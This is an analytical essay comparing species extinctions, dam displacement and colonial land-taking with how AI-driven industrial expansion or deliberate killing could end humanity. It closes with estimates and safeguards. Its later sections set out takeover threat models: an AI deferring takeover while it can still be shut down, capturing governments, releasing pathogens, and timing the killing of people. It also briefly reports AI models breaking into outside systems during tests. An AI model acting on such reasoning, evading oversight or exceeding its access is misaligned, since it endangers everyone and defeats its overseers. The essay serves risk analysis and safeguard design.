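In 2019 IPBES, the international panel that advises governments on biodiversity, published the largest study of why wild species are declining. Its list of causes, summarised by Díaz (2019) in *Science*, starts with changes in how people use land and sea. The panel attributed roughly 30 percent of the damage to these changes, ahead of hunting and fishing at 23 percent. A 2022 review by Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues also ranked land and sea use first. Most of the change on land comes from farming rather than building, since crops and pasture cover more than a third of all land. But ploughing a prairie is comparable to covering a wheat field with solar panels, because both stop the land from feeding whatever lived on it.

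Taking land for human use has reduced the populations of far more species than it has driven extinct. Invasive species have been the leading cause of extinctions so far. In 2023 IPBES found that they had played a part in 60 percent of recorded extinctions, many of them on islands, where rats and cats ate birds that had never had to escape a predator.

People have driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the 16th century, according to WWF's *What is the IPBES Global Assessment Report?* That is about 1 percent of known vertebrates. Do the Math's *Is the 6ME Hyperbole?*, a blog post deeply hostile to modern civilisation, estimates that 1 to 10 percent of all species have been lost so far and that 13 to 27 percent will be lost by 2100, compared with the more than 75 percent that defines a mass extinction.

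These counts understate the damage, because a species can outlive its habitat for decades. IPBES thinks that more than 500,000 of the 5.9 million land species no longer have enough habitat to survive in the long run, a figure repeated in Stacker's *1 million species are facing annihilation*. Ecologists estimate such delayed losses with a simple formula:

S = cA<sup>z</sup>

The species-area relationship is S = cA^z, where S is the number of species that a habitat of area A can hold, and c and z are constants fitted to field counts. With z at 0.25, a typical value, losing half the habitat eventually removes 16 percent of its species. Losing 90 percent of the habitat removes 44 percent of the species, and even losing 99 percent leaves nearly a third of them.

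The species that die out first are mostly those that live in one small place or eat one kind of food. Humans live on every continent and eat almost anything, so they should be among the last to die out. But a wide range does not guarantee survival. The passenger pigeon numbered in the billions across eastern North America and died out in 1914, mainly because of hunting, though the clearing of forests contributed.

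### The Chinese paddlefish

The Chinese paddlefish grew up to seven metres long and was once common in the Yangtze, as Zhang, Jarić and colleagues report in *Extinction of one of the world's largest freshwater fishes* (2020). Fishing had already reduced its numbers, and in the 1970s people still caught about 25 tonnes a year, according to Mongabay (2020). In 1981 engineers built the Gezhouba Dam across the river. The dam cut the fish off from its only spawning ground, according to Interconnected Risks' *Chinese Paddlefish extinction*.

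By 1993 too few paddlefish were left to keep the species going, EcoWatch reports. In 2003 researchers fitted a transmitter to the last one known to have been seen alive, released it and soon lost the signal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the species died out between 2005 and 2010.

The dam left most of the river unchanged but removed one thing the fish needed in order to breed. The adults, which lived for decades, survived in the river but could no longer reproduce. Fishing killed fish deliberately, but the dam alone would probably still have driven the species to extinction, only later, so the extinction was close to a pure side effect.

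The same dam blocked the Chinese sturgeon, which began to spawn just below it. China also set up a hatchery for the sturgeon as part of the dam project. The species has narrowly survived because it adapted a little better than the paddlefish and because China spent money on conserving it.

Unlike the paddlefish, people don't depend on a single place to reproduce. If a dam floods their valley, they can move to another, and they can work out what is happening to them. The paddlefish is a better guide to what would happen if industry deprived everyone at once of something they need, such as sunlight.

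### What survives next to people

Ants as a group are doing well, whatever happens to those under the skyscraper in Yudkowsky's example. The world has roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million per person, and some species thrive under pavements. Pigeons and rats live in nearly every large city. Most species near humans have survived two centuries of industrial growth, although many have declined.

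Ants and rats thrive in cities, which is evidence against the idea that a dominant species wipes out whatever it ignores. But this evidence applies poorly to machines, because cities suit ants and rats for the same reasons they suit people: the air is breathable, the water is safe and there is food. Machines need none of these, and an automated industry would leave no food scraps for other species to eat.

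People also protect some species on purpose. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the dam the next year, but biologists had already moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they still live. In Washington State, dams on the Elwha River had kept salmon from the forests upstream for about a century. The S'Klallam people campaigned until the government removed the dams, as Do the Math describes.

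All this costs about $130 billion a year worldwide, or around 0.15 percent of economic output. That is more than a million times the share of resources that Greenblatt thinks an AI would need to give up to keep humanity alive. People still lose species, partly because they often spend the money only after a dam is built. Being willing to pay, even fairly generously, doesn't save a species unless somebody acts in the right place and in time. But humanity is one species and easy to find, and an AI could save it with a single decision.

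### People moved for dams

Dams have also harmed people, though on a smaller scale than they harmed the paddlefish. The World Commission on Dams found in 2000 that dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people, according to a passage reproduced by the World Rainforest Movement. Many more lost the fisheries and flood-watered fields they depended on. *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income* (Minard, 2010) describes a study estimating that about 400 million people were harmed in this way, five to ten times the number displaced.

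The World Bank estimated in 1994 that dams, roads and city building were displacing about 10 million people a year in developing countries. Michael Cernea, the sociologist who led that work, found that displaced people tended to lose their farmland, their jobs and their access to shared forests and pastures, as well as their homes. They ate less, fell ill more often, died younger and lost the neighbours who would have helped them.

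Compensation seldom made up for what people lost when dams displaced them. The anthropologist Thayer Scudder surveyed 50 large dams and found enough evidence to judge 44. Living standards fell for the people displaced by 36 of them and improved for those displaced by three. The campaign group International Rivers says in *Human Impacts of Dams* that most displaced people have been economically and culturally devastated, and Scudder's findings support this.

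Scudder knew the case of the Kariba Dam particularly well. In the late 1950s the colonial government moved 57,000 people to make way for the dam, on what is now the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe. Some villagers refused to leave, and in 1958 police shot eight of them dead. The rest went to poorer land, where hunger and disease killed more. As the lake rose, rangers in boats rescued several thousand stranded animals.

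The eight villagers died because they were obstacles, while the deaths on the poor land were a side effect. But most of the 57,000 lived, and displacement has impoverished far more people than it has killed. Displaced people nearly always had somewhere else to go, since even the largest reservoir covers a tiny part of a country. They could look for work in towns and buy food grown elsewhere. Their governments, even careless ones, wanted taxpayers and feared revolts. An industry that covered the planet and needed no people would remove all these protections.

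In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders moved tens of millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction. They then took grain from the villages to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, exporting more than four million tonnes in 1959. The famine killed perhaps 30 million people in about three years. The deaths did nothing to help the leaders produce steel, yet many officials kept collecting grain after they knew people were starving.

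The famine during China's Great Leap Forward is the nearest thing in history to industrial growth starving people on a vast scale. From 1961 the government imported grain and sent about 20 million workers back to the countryside. It had to because industry depended on workers who needed food. A closed production loop would not have this limit, since it would run without human workers.

### Land taken by settlers

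European colonisation is harder to classify, because it combined land-taking with epidemics and deliberate killing. The population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90 percent in the century or so after 1492. Diseases that nobody understood caused most of the deaths, while construction contributed little. War, hunger and forced labour made the diseases deadlier.

Newfoundland offers a clearer case of people losing their habitat. The Beothuk, who numbered perhaps a thousand, lived on salmon, seals and seabirds in summer and caribou in winter. European fishing crews settled the coves and river mouths, and the Beothuk, who mostly avoided them, retreated inland, where there was too little to eat. Settlers killed some of them, and tuberculosis killed others. A few settlers tried to make peace, but too late. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died in 1829, though Mi'kmaq tradition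 holds that some survivors had joined other peoples. Beothuk society disappeared largely because settlers who came for the fish took the places where the Beothuk caught theirs.

In California the intent was much plainer. After the gold rush began in 1848, silt from the mines choked salmon rivers, and settlers' livestock ate the acorns and seeds that Native people gathered. When hungry Native people killed cattle, settlers and militias responded with massacres, which the state often paid for. The governor predicted in 1851 that war would continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct". By about 1870 the Native population had fallen from about 150,000 to 30,000.

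The historian Benjamin Madley, who calls this a genocide, counted between roughly 9,500 and 16,000 killings. That is 8 to 13 percent of the fall in population, though the true number must be higher than the records show. Hunger, disease and forced labour account for much of the rest. It is hard to say how many would have died without the massacres, because each cause made the others worse. Hunger led to raids, raids led to killings, and killings drove survivors away from the remaining food.

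The settlement of California suggests that a slow side-effect extinction would probably soon involve deliberate killing. It also shows that the stronger side needn't agree on a motive. Some settlers wanted Native people dead, others wanted only the land, and many wanted labourers. The demand for labour helped some Native people survive, as did the reservations, bad as they were.

### What data centres take

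People now measure the side effects of data centres more closely than those of any other part of the machine economy. The table compares some of the largest local effects with national or world totals. The local figures for land and power come from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), and the water figure comes from the German broadcaster DW. The figures for air and heat are measurements from Gauld, Varon and colleagues' *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) and Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). The comparisons in the last column are rough calculations.

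| Effect | Locally | Beside a larger total |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 1,200 acres of farmland for one campus in Indiana | about 0.0001 percent of US farmland |
| Power | one Indiana campus raises peak demand from 2.8 gigawatts to over 7 | about 0.6 percent of US peak demand |
| Water | nearly 2 billion gallons in northern Virginia in 2023 | what the US withdraws in nine minutes |
| Air | 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from one gas plant | about 0.1 percent of US emissions |
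| Heat | air 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer just downwind | world warmed by less than 0.0001 °C by the heat of all data centres |

A data centre's power supply often needs more land than its campus. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid describe a Texas solar farm that covers 2,300 acres and produces 300 megawatts in full sun, or perhaps 75 megawatts averaged over day and night. Running a one-gigawatt data centre on such farms would take about 31,000 acres, some 26 times the area of the Indiana campus. In Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, the power lines and substations for one large new electricity user affect between 1,120 and 3,800 acres, mostly in farming country.

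Data-centre developers generally have to find a willing seller, but power companies can often force a sale. In Maryland, landowners refused to let surveyors onto their farms for a 67-mile power line that would partly serve data centres in Virginia. The power company sued, and in 2025 a federal judge ordered the landowners to let the surveyors in. Even so, data centres have pushed out very few people compared with dams.

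*Data Centers* (2026), a paper on Brazil and other places, argues that hospitals and warehouses take land too, and that critics should show that data centres do more harm than comparable projects. This is a fair point about zoning, but it matters less for side-effect extinction, where the danger comes from how much industry is built, whatever it makes.

A data centre's water use depends heavily on its design. Counting the water that power plants use, an air-cooled data centre running on wind power needs about 0.04 litres for each kilowatt-hour, while a water-cooled one running on coal needs about 4.1. Air cooling takes more electricity, so operators partly trade one resource for the other. A single data centre that uses a lot of water can strain a dry town's supply, even though the national total is small.

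The air-pollution figure comes from the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in nearby Memphis. Gauld and colleagues used a NASA satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide every hour. Average levels within 10 kilometres of the plant were 50 percent higher in the spring and summer of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Winds had weakened only slightly, and an older power station next door emitted too little to explain the change. The satellite tends to read low, so the researchers corrected its readings using monitors on the chimneys of seven other power plants.

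Their estimate is about 19 times what regulators expected from the 41 permanent turbines they had approved for the site. The company was instead running up to 69 temporary turbines, and by late July only 14 of them had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, so most of this pollution was avoidable. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030. If turbines as dirty as the uncontrolled ones in Southaven supplied 27 gigawatts nonstop, they would add about 3 percent to US nitrogen oxide emissions.

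### Warmer neighbourhoods

The Arizona researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centres near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The data centres drew between 36 and 169 megawatts. Some cars drove upwind of the sites while others drove downwind, so changes in the weather affected both sets of readings. The downwind air was up to 2.2 °C warmer, and the difference faded within about 500 metres. Four sites in one desert city are a small sample, but the researchers measured the warming directly.

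Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported much greater warming in *The data heat island effect*. Using satellite readings of ground temperature around more than 6,700 data centres outside dense cities, they found that the ground was on average 2 °C warmer after a data centre opened. At a distance of 4.5 kilometres, the warming was still 1 °C. They calculated that it could affect more than 340 million people, and outlets such as Fortune (2026) brought the claim to a wide audience.

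Waste heat can't explain this. Most data centres built in the past draw 2 megawatts or less. Spread over a circle 4.5 kilometres in radius, 2 megawatts is 0.03 watts per square metre, which is less than the global average for human waste heat. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites were just measuring new buildings, whose roofs get hotter in the sun than grass does. Peter Judge (2026), of the data-centre industry's Uptime Institute, also thinks waste heat contributes very little at present.

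Roofs would explain hot ground on the site, but they explain warm ground four kilometres away no better than waste heat does. The distant warming probably comes from other development nearby, or from the method, which compares each place with its own past rather than with similar places that got no data centre. The Arizona result is more reliable.

The most useful part of that result is how quickly the heat fades, which is why people can live beside the Indiana campus, at New Carlisle, as they can in hot city centres. At full power the campus gives off over 200 watts per square metre, more than the 172 that would make nearly the whole Earth unlivable outdoors if released across its surface. Mild local warming today is therefore a poor guide to conditions on a planet covered in industry.

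Power from fossil fuels warms the world through its carbon dioxide emissions as well as its heat. All the electricity that data centres used in 2025 ended up as heat. Releasing that much heat every year indefinitely would warm the planet by about 0.00008 °C, including climate feedbacks. The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes a year now. One year of emissions at the current rate warms the planet by about the same amount.

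The two amounts are equal only for the first year, because carbon dioxide builds up and waste heat doesn't. Ten years of emissions at the present rate would cause ten times as much warming. Clean power would end those emissions, but the machines would still give off heat.

### Refusing to build

Many American communities have decided that they don't want data centres. By early November 2026, more than 300 local moratoriums were in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). New York has a statewide pause on the largest data centres, though *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other states hesitant to copy it. California cities and counties have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June (LAist, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). Woodford County adopted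 Kentucky's first permanent ban in September (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*).

Voters also chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local measures on data centres they decided in 2026, as Greenwood reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). By Hunter's count, they approved 33 of 34 proposals to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would have encouraged them. In a Gallup poll in March, 71 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area.

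This is good evidence that people can still stop construction, and that they don't wait for a disaster before trying. They complain mainly about electricity bills and water. Some towns, such as Oshkosh in Wisconsin, acted before any developer had applied. The federal government is trying to make building easier, and on 3 December President Trump signed a law to speed up permits for power plants and other infrastructure. But data centres seldom need a federal permit, so the county or state usually decides.

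However, fewer than 1 percent of the almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States have a moratorium, so a developer turned away by one can try another. None of these measures limits total building, and the world's data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The pauses most often last one year. Many run out between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when local governments will have to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or start taking applications again.

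## How side-effect extinction compares with deliberate killing

Premise 2 is that people cannot stop the system. They would try to stop it once construction began to starve or overheat them, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to kill them first. Construction could then lead to human extinction long before it had grown large enough to kill everyone as a side effect.

People can still stop today's AI, so premise 2 remains a forecast about later systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, an AI would need to be much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities are not purely hypothetical, since Claude models have already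 got into outsiders' systems during Anthropic's security tests.

### Why an AI might kill people first

In 2026, the researcher John Clark Levin disagreed with Greenblatt about how many people would die after a takeover. He thinks that people who expected the oceans to boil would fight desperately, and that either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

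Levin argues that construction could kill people who had never fought back only if the AI took away everyone's power almost instantly and without bloodshed. The AI would also need an oddly precise amount of concern for people, enough to choose a gentle takeover but too little to stop it killing billions afterwards.

The first half of this argument fits the settlement of California, where raids by hungry people led to massacres. The second half is weaker, because an AI might avoid killing out of caution. Greenblatt points out that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, while a patient AI could keep gathering power.

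Conquerors have often gained control with few deaths. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, gives the example of the Netherlands in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. But most of the Dutch expected to survive the occupation, whereas people facing a famine would have less to lose by fighting.

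Levin also expects either few deaths or something close to extinction, because defences tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers.

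The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers in a crash hit the same ground at the same moment, whereas people live in very different places. Warming of 12 K would kill billions but leave the Arctic coasts habitable, which is the kind of middling outcome Levin thinks unlikely. His argument from growth is better. If industry doubled every year, its waste heat would go from warming the Earth by 6 K to warming it by 42 K in only about three years. A large group of survivors could last only if something stopped the growth.

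### How long people would be a threat

Soares's main example of a threat was people building a rival superintelligence. Christiano replied, under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He thought this would cut the chance of serious trouble to much less than one in a billion.

Guarding humanity would take a smaller share of an AI's energy as its economy grew. As a rough calculation, suppose the AI assigns five robot guards to each person, and each guard uses a kilowatt. Guarding eight billion people would take 40 trillion watts, twice the power humanity uses now. A new machine economy couldn't spare that much. After energy use had doubled ten times from today's level, the guards would use 0.2 percent of the total. If industry captured all the Sun's light, they would use about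 one part in ten trillion.

Killing everyone would therefore be most useful to an AI during a limited period, when its machines could run without people but people might still be able to wreck them or build a competitor. Before then, the machines would still need human miners and engineers, so killing everyone would destroy the AI's own industry. Afterwards, the industry would be so large that guards would be enough to protect it. If the industry doubled ten times during that period, the period would last ten years at one doubling a year, or ten weeks at one doubling a week.

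Guards would remove the threat, but people would still starve if the AI went on covering the farmland.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines side-effect extinction with deliberate killing. In one of its endings, the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The AI could try to seize power openly at the end of 2027, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. The two countries let it set up special economic zones full of robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

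By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and much of the ocean. The AI easily gets permission to build where people live, because it has captured governments and the media. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people "too much of an impediment". It spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill survivors in bunkers and submarines.

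The AI in AI 2027 kills everyone deliberately, even though its motive is to clear them out of the way of construction. Unlike in Levin's account, the people don't fight. Most are enjoying a lavish basic income and extraordinary entertainment. Greenblatt noted that by that stage the killing barely affects the AI's hold on power. The AI gains some land a little sooner. A summary on the scenario's website gives a simpler order of events, in which the AI builds enough robots, kills everyone and then carries on industrialising.

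Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the attack would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that people in a world advancing this quickly would also have far better technology, and asks what would happen if both sides had it. This is a good objection if people have AI they can trust, but in the scenario they don't, because the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal at humanity's expense.

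### The RAND study

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI that tried to cause human extinction could succeed.

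Nuclear weapons would probably fail to kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but exploding them all would raise less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the farmland. Pathogens could come closer, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that several pathogens together could be almost 100 percent lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off.

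Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, who could move towards the poles. But Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

That amount looks far too small. The atmosphere already holds roughly 300,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest of these gases, and it adds less than 0.01 watts of heat per square metre. A thousand times as much, or 300 million tonnes, would add 6 or 7 watts and warm the Earth by about 5 K. Harvests would fail across the tropics, but people could still live and farm in the far north.

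Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". In his account, an AI would need four things:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

He is right about missiles and pathogens, because somebody has to use them. But the team studied only weapons and climate change, so its conclusion about intent doesn't extend to factories and farmland. For side-effect extinction, an AI would need to control industry and be able to run it without people. It wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction, and it wouldn't need to hide what it was building if nobody could stop it.

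The gases could even build up without anyone intending it. Industry now leaks about 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year, much of it from electrical equipment. If industry grew a thousandfold and stayed as leaky, it would release nine million tonnes a year. If industry then doubled every year, cumulative emissions would pass 300 million tonnes within six years.

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that RAND started at the wrong point. It argues that an AI would not need to kill many people to gain control, and could afterwards bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". This is a strong reply to the problem of isolated survivors, which is hardest for an attacker who has to finish quickly, but it doesn't show that an AI could gain control.

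### The estimates

Several people have estimated the probability of these outcomes, but their estimates are judgements that can't be checked against any record of past takeovers. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent but told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reports.

Many published figures also mix extinction with other disasters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the same company, gave a clearer estimate in September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says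 There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that he considers current risks low and that his estimate assumes a lack of proper safeguards.

| Estimate | Conditional on | Extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | None given | About 50% chance that billions die |
| Critch, 2024 | Nothing | 35% from loss of control, plus 50% from industrial dehumanization | None given |
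| Greenblatt, 2025, all causes | Takeover | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |
| Greenblatt, 2025, industrial expansion only | Takeover | About 15% | About 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Levin, 2026 | Nothing | 29%, including cases where an AI keeps a tiny remnant captive | 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | None given | About 89% of people die on average |
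| Hubinger, 2026 | No proper safeguards | More than 10% within ten years | None given |

Greenblatt explains his arithmetic most fully, in an essay published by Redwood Research. He gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is about 70 percent. He then adjusts for stronger motives, which he considers 30 percent likely, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

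He adds to this a 4 percent chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people. He also adds a 5 percent chance that the takeover kills everyone if industrial expansion doesn't. The total is about 23 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to roughly half of humanity.

So industrial expansion accounts for nearly two-thirds of Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk. He includes AIs that kill people for being mildly in the way, so not all of that is side-effect extinction. He also calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes", and his figures have changed a lot since 2023, when his rough estimates implied a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover.

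Levin's 89 percent is much higher than Greenblatt's 50, but part of the gap may come from how he defines a takeover. If about half of humanity dies in his 8 percent of middling cases, his overall figures imply that 33 percent of people die on average. Dividing that by 37 percent, the combined chance of the middling and extreme cases, gives 89 percent. So he seems to count only cases where more than 1 percent of people die as takeovers. If bloodless takeovers made up another 10 percent of all outcomes, his figure would fall to about 70 percent.

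Critch's two numbers add up to 85 percent because the 50 percent covers only worlds that avoid a fatal loss of control, as he explains in a reply under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. By his numbers, if humanity survives the first danger, it has a 77 percent chance of dying from the second. He puts 80 percent of the second risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. That copy of the essay gives this portion as 44 percent, but 80 percent of 50 is 40, the figure in the other copy, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. His 50 percent also includes extinction through war, so it is not an estimate of side-effect extinction alone.

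Christiano gave no percentages for separate causes, but he ranked them. He thought three were each more likely than an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills people for resources:

1. Powerful AIs are in conflict with each other.
2. A weak AI kills many people during its takeover.
3. An AI has unusual preferences, such as disliking humans or wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

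This ranks motives, so it doesn't put side-effect extinction last. Two AIs racing to out-build each other could ruin the climate without wanting anyone dead, and so could an AI that wanted the Earth for its data centre. Christiano, Greenblatt and Critch all take death by industry seriously, whatever starts it. Unlike them, Levin expects deliberate killing to come first. He also argues that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona, and that a powerful AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so left it much worse off. Anthropic's own incidents don't seem to fit this pattern, since it judged that its models had been reckless in pursuing a task.

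### Warning, ability and survivors

If industry doubled every year, its construction would give people years of warning, but the warning would be easy to misread. Five years before industry released enough heat to warm the Earth by 6 K, it would be releasing a thirty-second of that amount, which is still about 15 times humanity's waste heat today. The factories and power stations would be obvious, but their heat would have warmed the planet by less than half a degree.

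An attack with a pathogen might come without warning. In AI 2027, most people die within hours of the first symptoms. To prevent such an attack, people would have to either notice the preparations, such as orders for laboratory equipment or DNA, or find the plan inside the AI.

An attack also requires much less industry than side-effect extinction. The AI needs a laboratory, which fits in one building, and enough mines, power stations and chip plants to keep itself running afterwards. Construction becomes deadly on a global scale after industry has doubled something like ten times from today's level. An AI that wanted everyone dead could therefore probably act years before its factories could kill them. This is the best argument for expecting deliberate killing to come first, but it applies only to an AI with a reason to want people dead.

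Both side-effect extinction and deliberate killing would have trouble eliminating the last survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who said the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is "incredibly difficult". Pathogens miss people in submarines and on remote islands. Heat and darkness reach the islands, but people in well-stocked shelters could hold out for a time.

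Deliberate killing and the side effects of industry could together cause extinction even if neither would alone. Suppose a deliberately released pathogen kills 99.99 percent of people and the AI ignores the 800,000 who are left. They are too few and too scattered to stop its industry, which keeps growing until it makes the islands and valleys they live in uninhabitable.

### Safeguards

This table compares how the main safeguards would work against each route.

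| Safeguard | Against a pathogen | Against construction |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters, vaccines and disease monitoring | Directly useful | No use against heat or lost farmland |
| Sealed shelters | Useful unless the AI hunts for them | Useful in cold and darkness, less so in heat |
| Caps on industry's land, energy and waste heat | No direct use | Directly useful |
| Off switches and limits on automated AI research | Useful before a takeover | Useful before a takeover |
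| Industry that still needs human workers | An AI that kills its workers stops its own machines | Growth stops if the workers starve |

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic monitoring and restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases. Only the last would limit the damage from construction. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

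Caps on land and energy would be fairly easy to monitor, since satellites can detect solar farms and hot power stations. Enforcing them would be harder, because that takes a government that is willing to shut down profitable industry and still able to. Caps would therefore have to come early, when the climate showed little sign of harm, and like any other law they would be useless after a takeover.

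Critch would strictly prohibit fully automated AI research, in which AI improves AI without people in charge, while allowing many other uses. The ban is meant to prevent loss of control, so it could stop both a pathogen attack and an unstoppable building programme. It would do less about companies that automate mining and manufacturing with AI that obeys them.

He also favours laws that require human involvement in industry, partly so that someone is accountable. How much these laws protected people would depend on the work people did. Machines could carry on without a manager who only approved their plans. A crew that a smelter couldn't run without would be protected until machines could do its work, and every company would save money by training machines to do it.
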